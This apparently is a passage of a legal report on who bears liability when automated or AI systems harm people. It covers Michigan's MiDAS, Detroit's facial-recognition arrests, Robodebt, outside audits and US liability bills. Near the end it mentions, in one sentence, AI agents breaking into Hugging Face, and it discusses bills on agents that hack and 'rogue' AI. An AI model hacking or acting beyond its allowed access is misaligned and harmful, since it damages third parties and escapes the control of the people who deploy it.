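In a 2021 ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan examined what each official had known. The agency's head of policy, a lawyer, testified that he had repeatedly advised against the fraud rules but that his advice "went unheeded". The record did not establish whether he had advised the current director, her predecessor or both. The director testified that the agency knew by 2013 or 2014 that its forms might be inadequate.

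The state's Auditor General published a report in June 2015. In August the director switched off automatic fraud decisions after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. The US Department of Labor warned her in September that an automated system is not allowed to decide that someone committed fraud. She replied that the agency's staff had found no such limit in the regulations. In November the department formally found a violation.

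This timeline partly helps the director, because she stopped the automatic decisions before the federal warning. But the court found no sign that she had addressed the rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud, or the uninformative forms sent out under her name. The court dismissed the claims against three other officials, including one who managed debt collection and said she had not known of the problems until 2017.

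The claim that 93% of MiDAS's fraud findings were wrong is widely repeated. The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) attributed the figure to the Auditor General's review of 22,000 cases, but the plaintiffs' lawyers later conceded that they had taken it from news articles and that the state had never produced the report. The agency itself estimated that computer errors led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

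### Who paid for MiDAS

By 2021, the only claim left in the federal case was that officials and contractors had taken people's property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond. Qualified immunity protects officials from such claims unless earlier law had clearly established that conduct like theirs was unconstitutional.

The federal appeal court for Michigan, the Sixth Circuit, had rejected this defence in 2019, when the plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS cut off benefits with no hearing. But by 2023 the evidence showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits, and that the agency had sent them notices and allowed 30 days to appeal before it collected anything. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the court gave the director and the head of policy immunity because no earlier case had clearly condemned such a procedure. The majority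 called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" but held that each official answers only for their own acts. Judge Batchelder dissented. She wrote that the two officials appeared to "argue their incompetence as an excuse", and thought a jury should decide.

Bauserman and others had more success by suing the agency itself in the state courts. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that the state can owe damages for violating its own constitution, with two exceptions. One applies when the legislature has already provided an adequate remedy. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* notes that governmental immunity is no defence to these claims. The state is also responsible for what its agents do, so a claimant need not work out which official was most to blame. Two of the three dissenters objected that only the legislature should create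 this right to sue.

Michigan settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports about 3,000 claimants, which works out to an average of less than $7,000 each. Most of the 40,000 people wrongly accused were not among the claimants.

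### Wrongful arrests in Detroit

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 and held him for 30 hours. Software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a 2018 video of a shoplifter, as White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. A woman who had seen the shoplifter only on the video then picked Williams out of a set of photographs. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* says that the police had no policy on face recognition when they ran the search and had not trained officers in its dangers, and that the detective left important facts out of his request for an arrest warrant.

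Williams sued under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids arrest without good grounds, and Michigan's civil rights law. Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 without admitting liability. The settlement bars police from arresting anyone on a face match alone. MIRS News' *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* reports that police also may not put someone in a line-up because of a face match unless independent and reliable evidence also links the person to the crime.

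The rule on line-ups deals with the risk that a witness can repeat the software's mistake. If the real thief isn't in the database, the software may return the innocent person who looks most like him. Police then show a witness that person's photograph along with those of several strangers who look less like the thief. The witness is likely to choose the same person because of the same resemblance, so the choice adds little evidence to the original match.

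The agreement also requires Detroit to train its officers for four years and to audit every case since February 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant, according to Acker and O'Hara (2023) in *Williams v. City of Detroit*. Police must tell the prosecutor if the only evidence was a match, or a match plus a line-up, according to the ACLU (2024). The police do this audit themselves, but a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

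In February 2023, before these rules were in place, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking while she was getting children ready for school. Gander Newsroom's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025) reports that she was eight months pregnant and spent 10 hours in jail. Police had run a petrol station video through face recognition and put her photograph in a line-up, and the victim chose it. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

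In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy ruled for the detective in *Woodruff v. Oliver* (U.S. District Court, 2025). She called the case "troubling for many reasons" (Michigan Chronicle, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman*) but found that Woodruff had not proved a lack of probable cause. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the detective did not immediately know of evidence that would have cleared Woodruff, and that Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

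The same thing happened in New York in April 2025. Police arrested a man after a facial recognition search and a photo line-up, although he was about eight inches (20 cm) taller than the man the victim had described. He spent more than two days in jail.

The gross negligence threshold matters little in such cases, even in Michigan. False arrest is an intentional tort because the officer means to make the arrest, and Michigan officers are usually immune from such claims if they acted in good faith. A wrongly arrested person therefore tends to rely on the US Constitution.

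### Deliberate indifference

Woodruff's detective could be held liable only for what she herself knew and did, but the city of Detroit knew more. Before Woodruff's arrest, its police had wrongly arrested Williams and another man, Michael Oliver, after face searches, and both had sued. Under US constitutional law, a city can be liable for a failure like this if it showed "deliberate indifference" to people's rights.

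The test for deliberate indifference differs for individuals and cities. For individuals, the US Supreme Court held in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a case about violence in prison, that an official is deliberately indifferent only if they know of a substantial risk of serious harm and disregard it. An official who should have noticed the risk but didn't is not liable, however careless they were. This test is harder to meet than Michigan's definition of gross negligence and close to Texas's, which also requires awareness of the risk.

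A claimant suing a city has to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Under *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), a failure to train staff can count if the need for training was obvious. Showing that usually takes a pattern of similar violations. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), a prosecutor's office had withheld evidence in four earlier cases, but the court held that these were too different from Thompson's to alert the office to a need for training.

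Two earlier false arrests, both based on face searches and line-ups, would resemble Woodruff's case more closely than that. But no judge decided whether they were enough, because Woodruff and Detroit agreed to drop the city from her case in November 2024. Oliver's case settled too. The city had argued that he had not proved any policy or custom that caused a violation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*.

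Deliberate indifference also requires a violation of a constitutional right, so careless use of the software is not enough if police had probable cause. Gross negligence has no such requirement, but in Michigan it applies only to individual employees. A claim of deliberate indifference can seek damages from the city itself, but not from the state, because the federal statute behind these lawsuits does not allow it.

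### Robodebt and misfeasance in public office

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made the same mistake as Michigan's income spreading, but on a much larger scale. It was also simple automation, with no machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly among 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the government demanded repayment unless the person could prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The scheme raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people.

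The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before it began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with social security law. The proposal to Cabinet left out this advice. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled several times that debts based on averaging had no legal basis. The government did not ask the tribunal's upper level to review these rulings and kept the scheme running. In 2018 an outside law firm gave a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The government did not concede that averaging was unlawful until November 2019.

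These warnings were more specific than most of those about MiDAS because they identified the unlawful step. They came close to giving officials the knowledge required for misfeasance in public office, a common-law tort. Officials commit it if they use their power intending to injure someone, or if they know that they are acting unlawfully and will probably cause harm. They also commit it if they suspect both and go ahead without caring. The leading English case is *Three Rivers District Council v. Bank of England*, in which people who had lost money in a failed bank sued its regulator.

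An official who honestly believes that a scheme is lawful has not committed misfeasance, even if a few minutes' reading would have corrected the belief. Failing to do that reading could still be gross negligence under a test that doesn't require awareness. But an official who suspects that a scheme is unlawful and avoids asking for advice may have committed misfeasance.

| Test | Whom it applies to | What they must have known | What else the claimant must prove |
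|---|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence in Michigan | Public employees | Knowledge helps but the statute does not expressly require it | The employee's conduct was the most direct cause |
| Deliberate indifference, individual | Officials in some constitutional claims, such as those about prison safety | The risk of serious harm | A violation of a clearly established right |
| Deliberate indifference, city | Cities and other local bodies | An obvious need to act, usually from similar past violations | The city's policy, custom or failure to train caused a violation |
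| Misfeasance in public office | Public officials | That the act was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or a suspicion of both | Loss caused by the act, or an intention to injure that led to loss |

The government settled the first Robodebt class action in 2020 by agreeing to pay A$112 million on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 called the scheme a massive failure of public administration, but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. The Royal Commission then obtained internal documents and concluded that elements of misfeasance appeared to exist. The claimants used the new evidence in an appeal, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Because the case settled, no court decided whether anyone had committed misfeasance.

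Individual officials mainly faced professional consequences. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025. A breach of the code is easier to prove than misfeasance, but proving one does not compensate the people who received false debts.

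### Vendors, policy and legal advice

Officials and vendors often blame each other. In the 2021 case, FAST, the company that built MiDAS, argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. The court rejected this defence because FAST had promised that its system would comply with the law, and Michigan law at the time required the agency to appoint "representatives" to examine claims. A computer is not a representative. The court added that "just following orders" has not been a respected defence since the Second World War. It let the claims against FAST and CSG continue but did not rule that FAST was liable.

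Michigan's immunity statute covers agencies, employees and volunteers but does not list contractors. A vendor might therefore be liable for ordinary negligence even if the official who bought its software would not be.

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) proposes tracing an AI system's harm through the decisions of everyone who shaped it, and dividing liability by how specific each person's intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. Hilbert writes mainly about AI companies and admits that how to decide each party's share is still unsolved. For MiDAS, this approach would put much of the responsibility on the agency, which controlled the logic trees, and smaller shares on CSG and FAST. Michigan courts look for the one most direct cause, so they can't divide liability among public employees this way.

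Following a policy protects an individual better than it protects an organisation. A detective who follows a written rule on face matches can argue that a reasonable officer would have done the same. But if the rule leads to unlawful arrests, it is evidence against the city, because the city chose it. A city also takes a legal risk if it has no policy, because buying a risky tool and giving officers no guidance may amount to a failure to train them.

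Legal advice is a good defence for an official who gave a competent lawyer all the facts and followed the answer, but a poor one for an official who looked only for advice that allowed the plan. The Robodebt officials who left an unfavourable opinion in draft would struggle to claim they relied on it. The MiDAS director did have staff search the regulations, but she described that search only in September 2015, after MiDAS had been accusing people for almost two years.

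An official who gives unwelcome advice can be in a stronger legal position than the official who receives it. The 2021 ruling held that MiDAS's head of policy was not responsible for the fraud rules, because he had argued against them and had no power to change them. The court still wanted a jury to consider the forms, which he had helped approve without checking whether they were legally adequate.

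## Should skipping or ignoring an outside audit count as gross negligence?

Like the officials behind MiDAS, organisations that use AI can ignore a warning, such as an audit finding, or never have the system checked. Ignoring a finding is easier to treat as gross negligence, because the organisation had been warned. An organisation that skips the audit may not know of the danger, and several legal tests depend on that knowledge.

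### Ignoring a finding

In the 1837 English case *Vaughan v. Menlove*, a man's haystack caught fire by itself and the fire spread to a neighbour's property. The neighbour had warned him, and he had replied that "he would chance it", according to Open Casebook's *Negligence*. At trial he insisted that the stack had been safe. Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard* records that the court held him to the caution of "a man of ordinary prudence", because a standard based on each person's own judgment would vary as much as the length of people's feet.

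Ordinary negligence could be proved without his reply. The reply would matter much more under a test like Texas's, because it suggests he understood the warning and went ahead anyway. An audit finding can provide the same evidence if it is specific. A hospital that reads "the software misses bleeds on images with the new processing" knows of a particular danger, which it would not learn from a general comment such as "testing could be more thorough."

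The finding also has to reach someone whose knowledge counts as the organisation's. According to Perrier's *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), some courts look only at what a company's "directing mind" knew, which usually means its top managers. Others add together what different employees knew. If auditors email a finding to an engineer who never passes it on, the company may count as knowing of the danger only under the second approach. Sending the full report to the board, as Brundage and colleagues propose, avoids that dispute. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois will require developers to keep an unredacted copy of each audit report for as long as they deploy the model, plus five years. A court could then find out what the auditors had told the developer.

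Auditors can be wrong, and a hasty repair can cause new faults. A company that investigates a finding, rejects it and writes down its reasons has not ignored it. Tesla had no such written response on record when the Benavides case came to trial. A company that needs three months for a repair can warn users or switch to a fallback in the meantime. If a company accepts that people may die and does none of these things, a court has good grounds to find it grossly negligent.

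### The eye examination in R v Rose

The Court of Appeal's *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017), usually cited as *R v Rose*, describes how a mother in Ipswich took her seven-year-old son, Vincent Barker, to an optician for a routine eye test on 15 February 2012. An assistant photographed the backs of his eyes, and the photographs showed a swollen optic nerve, a sign that any competent optometrist would have referred to a hospital urgently. The optometrist, Honey Rose, recorded nothing of concern and set his next appointment for a year later. Vincent died that July of a build-up of fluid on the brain, which surgeons could have treated at any time before the day he collapsed.

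Optometrists have a statutory duty to examine the inside of the eye, partly to detect conditions like this one. A jury convicted Rose of gross negligence manslaughter, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. According to the Law Gazette, the judges held that jurors may consider only what a reasonable optometrist would have known at the time of the breach, not what the missing examination would have shown. Without the examination, a reasonable optometrist would have known only that they might miss a fatal disease, which is less than the serious and obvious risk of death that manslaughter requires.

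The test is what a reasonable optometrist would have known, so the rule does not protect someone who is unusually ignorant. The result might have been different if Vincent had shown symptoms that pointed to danger. Rose had written on Vincent's record card that he had a few headaches over Christmas but they had gone, and the court treated the visit as entirely routine.

Stern (2017), Rose's barrister, quotes the judges' concern that a different ruling would make professionals guilty of manslaughter for carelessly omitting routine eye or blood tests. The judges left Rose's "serious breach of duty" to her regulator, which later suspended her, according to CMS's *Optometrist cleared of gross negligence manslaughter by the Court of Appeal*. The court also refused to let prosecutors appeal to the Supreme Court, according to AOP's *Acquittal stands for Honey Rose* (2017).

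A hospital manager who never had the scan-sorting software audited could make the same argument as Rose. The decision is also why the outcome under English law is uncertain for the manager who left five reports unopened. She would have learned their contents only by doing her job properly, so jurors might have to disregard them. But she could see five subject lines that read "patient safety", and Rose had no comparable sign.

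*R v Rose* applies only to manslaughter. In a civil claim, skipping a required examination can easily be ordinary negligence, and the Californian and German tests for gross negligence do not require the defendant to have been aware of the danger.

### Choosing not to know

When people avoid learning something so that they can deny knowing it, courts usually apply the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court treated the company as if it had known of the patent. It held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact very probably exists and to deliberately avoid confirming it.

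By analogy, an AI company might be wilfully blind if it cancelled an audit because its engineers expected bad news, or if it hired auditors and hid worrying test results from them. A hospital that never thought of commissioning an audit would not be wilfully blind, no matter how careless it was.

Perrier would go further. He suggests that a firm's decision not to run a cheap search of its own records, or to skip standard validation of an AI system, could be evidence of wilful blindness. He gives each fact a score for how easily the firm could have established it:

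score = (1 − error rate) / (1 + cost / reference cost)

If the score reaches a threshold, the law would treat the firm as knowing the fact. Suppose a hospital could test its software on old scans in one week, with a 10% chance of a wrong result, and the reference time is four weeks. The score is 0.9 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.72. For a 26-week outside audit with a 5% chance of error, the score is 0.95 / (1 + 26/4), or about 0.13. With a threshold of 0.7, the law would treat the hospital as knowing what the short test would have shown, but not what the audit would have shown.

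The method therefore works better against a skipped local test than against a skipped audit. It also depends heavily on figures that someone has to choose. If the reference time were one week instead of four, the short test would score only 0.45. The method also attributes knowledge to a firm when nobody there has it, which *R v Rose* does not allow in a manslaughter case.

### Negligence per se and presumptions

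A legislature could avoid the question of knowledge by requiring the audit. Many American courts apply a doctrine called negligence per se. If someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury it was meant to prevent, to a person it was meant to protect, the court treats the breach itself as negligence. The victim does not have to prove that a careful person would have taken the precaution.

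This doctrine establishes ordinary negligence, not gross negligence. Rose broke a statutory duty and was still not guilty of gross negligence manslaughter. Hospitals, police forces and benefits agencies also have few audit duties to break. In New York, breaking a city law, such as the one on hiring tools, is only evidence of negligence.

A rebuttable presumption is more flexible, because the court assumes something only until the other side disproves it. California already presumes negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, but that person can rebut the presumption by showing that they did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. A legislature could similarly presume gross negligence when an organisation skips a required audit and someone then suffers serious harm of a kind the audit should have covered. The organisation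 could rebut this by proving that it had tested the system equally well in another way, or that no competent auditor would have found the fault.

Such a presumption could also cover whether skipping the audit caused the harm. Suppose an audit would have had a 60% chance of finding a fault, and the hospital would then have had an 80% chance of repairing it in time. The chance that the audit would have prevented the death is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, so a family that had to prove this was more likely than not would narrowly lose. Making the hospital disprove causation would not change that result, because there is a 52% chance that the audit would have made no difference. The presumption would help the family if the hospital had kept too few records to estimate these chances, because the side with the burden of proof would then lose.

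A presumption of gross negligence should apply only in civil cases, because in a criminal trial it would conflict with the presumption of innocence. It would also need legislation in states such as Texas, where the statutory definition of gross negligence requires actual awareness of the risk.

### Using a dangerous system without testing it

Another argument is that using an untested system for high-stakes decisions is itself a gross deviation from reasonable care. The phrase "gross deviation" comes from the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have used for their criminal laws. The code applies it both to recklessness, which requires awareness of the risk, and to criminal negligence, which does not.

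Gillespie (2017), a barrister writing about health and safety law, contrasts Vincent's case with that of an employer who leaves a dangerous machine without a guard. Anyone can foresee a death from the unguarded machine without further investigation, but there was no such obvious danger from looking at Vincent's eyes. Gillespie adds that even an obvious risk does not automatically make negligence gross, and that "gross" means more than "very negligent".

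An untested driverless car on a public road is like the unguarded machine, because the company has introduced the danger and the dangers of cars are well known. An untested sepsis alert is closer to Vincent's case if nurses continue all their usual checks, since the patient was already ill and the software only gives staff another chance to notice the illness. If the hospital cuts those checks because it trusts the alert, the case becomes more like the unguarded machine. The argument is strongest when the AI replaces a safeguard or acts by itself.

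*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts use an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of whether the people behind it met the standard of care. Under that approach, a company that skipped the tests would have more counted against it if it had also left out a fallback. Buying a part from a reputable supplier does not always excuse a failure to test it. In a 1986 case about ordinary negligence, the English Court of Appeal held that the sports car maker TVR should have tested a carburettor that caused a fire, although Ford had used it for about twelve years.

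A hospital could reply that hardly any hospitals commission outside audits. Judge Hand rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their masters missed a forecast that led others to take shelter. Only one line supplied its tugs with radios at the time, but a suitable set cost little. Hand held the tugs' owner liable despite this custom, because courts must in the end decide what care requires.

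The decision is less useful for proving gross negligence, particularly under California's "extreme departure" definition. If 95 of 100 hospitals skip outside audits, a court could find all 95 negligent, but it could hardly call their conduct an extreme departure from what hospitals ordinarily do. This would change if most hospitals commissioned them, or if a hospital skipped even the local tests that others run.

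### Objections to punishing a skipped audit

If the law punishes companies only for ignoring audit findings, they have a reason to avoid audits. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a product has a fault that would do $16 million of harm, of which victims would recover only $4 million. An audit costs $300,000 and would find the fault, which costs $3 million to repair. Leaving a known fault in place would bring $20 million in punitive damages.

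A company that skips the audit can expect to pay $400,000 (a tenth of $4 million). One that commissions it can expect to pay $600,000 (the audit plus a tenth of the repair cost), so skipping the audit is cheaper. If skipping it could bring the same punitive damages, the expected cost of skipping would rise to $2.4 million. A company might still have its lawyers commission the audit and claim that the results are confidential legal advice. To prevent this, a court could refuse to let a company rely on an audit it will not disclose.

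Critics of an audit duty can also point out that companies would buy weak audits to protect themselves from liability. This is a good reason not to give a company automatic immunity for a clean report. Under California's SB 813, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case, so a victim can still show that the auditors tested too little or that the company withheld information from them, as the company that copied the fryer did.

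Hindsight is a harder problem. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat even unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. Hindsight doesn't change whether a company commissioned an audit, but an expert who already knows which scans the software misread can easily design a test that would have caught the errors. Jurors should therefore ask what a competent auditor would have tested at the time, in keeping with the approach in *R v Rose*.

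Small providers may be unable to pay for an outside audit. Under the Hand formula, a village clinic would not have to commission a $300,000 audit of its appointment system, but its patients are no less vulnerable than a large hospital's. The law could require the developer to pay for the main audit and the clinic to run a short local test. If a clinic cannot run even that test, it should still have a clinician check every decision.

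Some lawyers would prefer strict liability. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that AI agents will harm others. Under strict liability, nobody has to prove what the company knew or what an audit would have found. In the example above, if strict liability let victims recover all $16 million, the expected cost of skipping the audit would rise from $400,000 to $1.6 million. The company would then commission the audit even without the threat of punishment.

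Strict liability works less well if the company cannot pay or if victims never learn that software harmed them, as often happens with job applicants and benefit claimants. It also treats a company that concealed a fault the same as one that did everything right. A legal system can use strict liability for compensation and keep gross negligence for punishment.

### Bills that would narrow or widen liability

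Two American bills would protect some developers unless they had been at least reckless. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced one of them, the federal RISE Act, in June 2025. It would shield developers from civil claims over mistakes their AI makes when professionals such as doctors use it, provided the developers publish information about how their models work and their known failures. Developers would lose this protection for recklessness or wilful misconduct.

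The other is Illinois's SB 3444, which is separate from the state's new audit law. Its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covers disasters in which a frontier model contributes to killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or to $1 billion of property damage. The developer would not be liable if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and a report on its tests, and followed the protocol before release. The protocol must state "whether and how" the developer will use third parties to assess risks, so a developer could state that it will not use any.

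OpenAI supported the bill, according to Quartz (2026), which cites Wired. The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments committee in May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

Both bills would give developers less reason to look for dangers if courts read "reckless" as requiring that the developer knew of them. A developer that was grossly negligent but did not know of the risk could then keep its protection, although the Illinois bill would require it to follow its own published testing procedures.

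Most of the recent proposals in Congress would widen liability instead. The AI LEAD Act of 2025, from Senators Hawley and Durbin, would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care", the ordinary negligence standard. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's proposals would set back American AI and the economy.

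Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would face civil and criminal liability for failing to build reasonable safeguards if they "knew, or had reason to know" that an agent could hack. The words "had reason to know" could cover a developer that saw warning signs and never tested for the danger. People who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would also be liable. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help a patient whose scan an AI system misread.

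According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act comes closer to strict liability. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, it would let people sue developers when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. It would also leave state law in place. A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would instead combine a duty of care for AI companies with a federal override of state AI laws.

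*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Wider liability is now more likely, but most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has called for independent audits before release, the National Law Review reports. If Congress required these audits, courts would find it much easier to treat skipping one as negligence.

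### Facts that raise or lower the degree of fault

This table synthesizes the cases and laws discussed above. No court has adopted it as a test, and jurisdictions weigh each fact differently.

| Question | Raises the degree of fault | Lowers the degree of fault |
|---|---|---|
| How specific was the warning? | Auditors identified the fault and a remedy | Auditors made only general criticisms |
| Who received it? | Someone with the power to act | Only staff who could not change anything |
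| What did the organisation do next? | Nothing, or it hid the finding | It took temporary precautions, or investigated and recorded good reasons to disagree |
| Why was there no outside audit? | Managers expected bad news or broke a legal duty | No law required one, and thorough local tests found nothing |
| Were there other signs of danger? | Repeated errors or complaints | None, despite careful monitoring |
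| How bad was the foreseeable harm? | Death, injury or jail was likely | Serious harm was very unlikely |
| Was a fallback available? | Yes, at low cost | No, or it would have caused comparable harm |
| What part did the AI play? | It acted alone or replaced a human check | It added to checks that continued as before |
| What did similar organisations do? | Most took the precaution | None did, and nobody had warned that this was dangerous |
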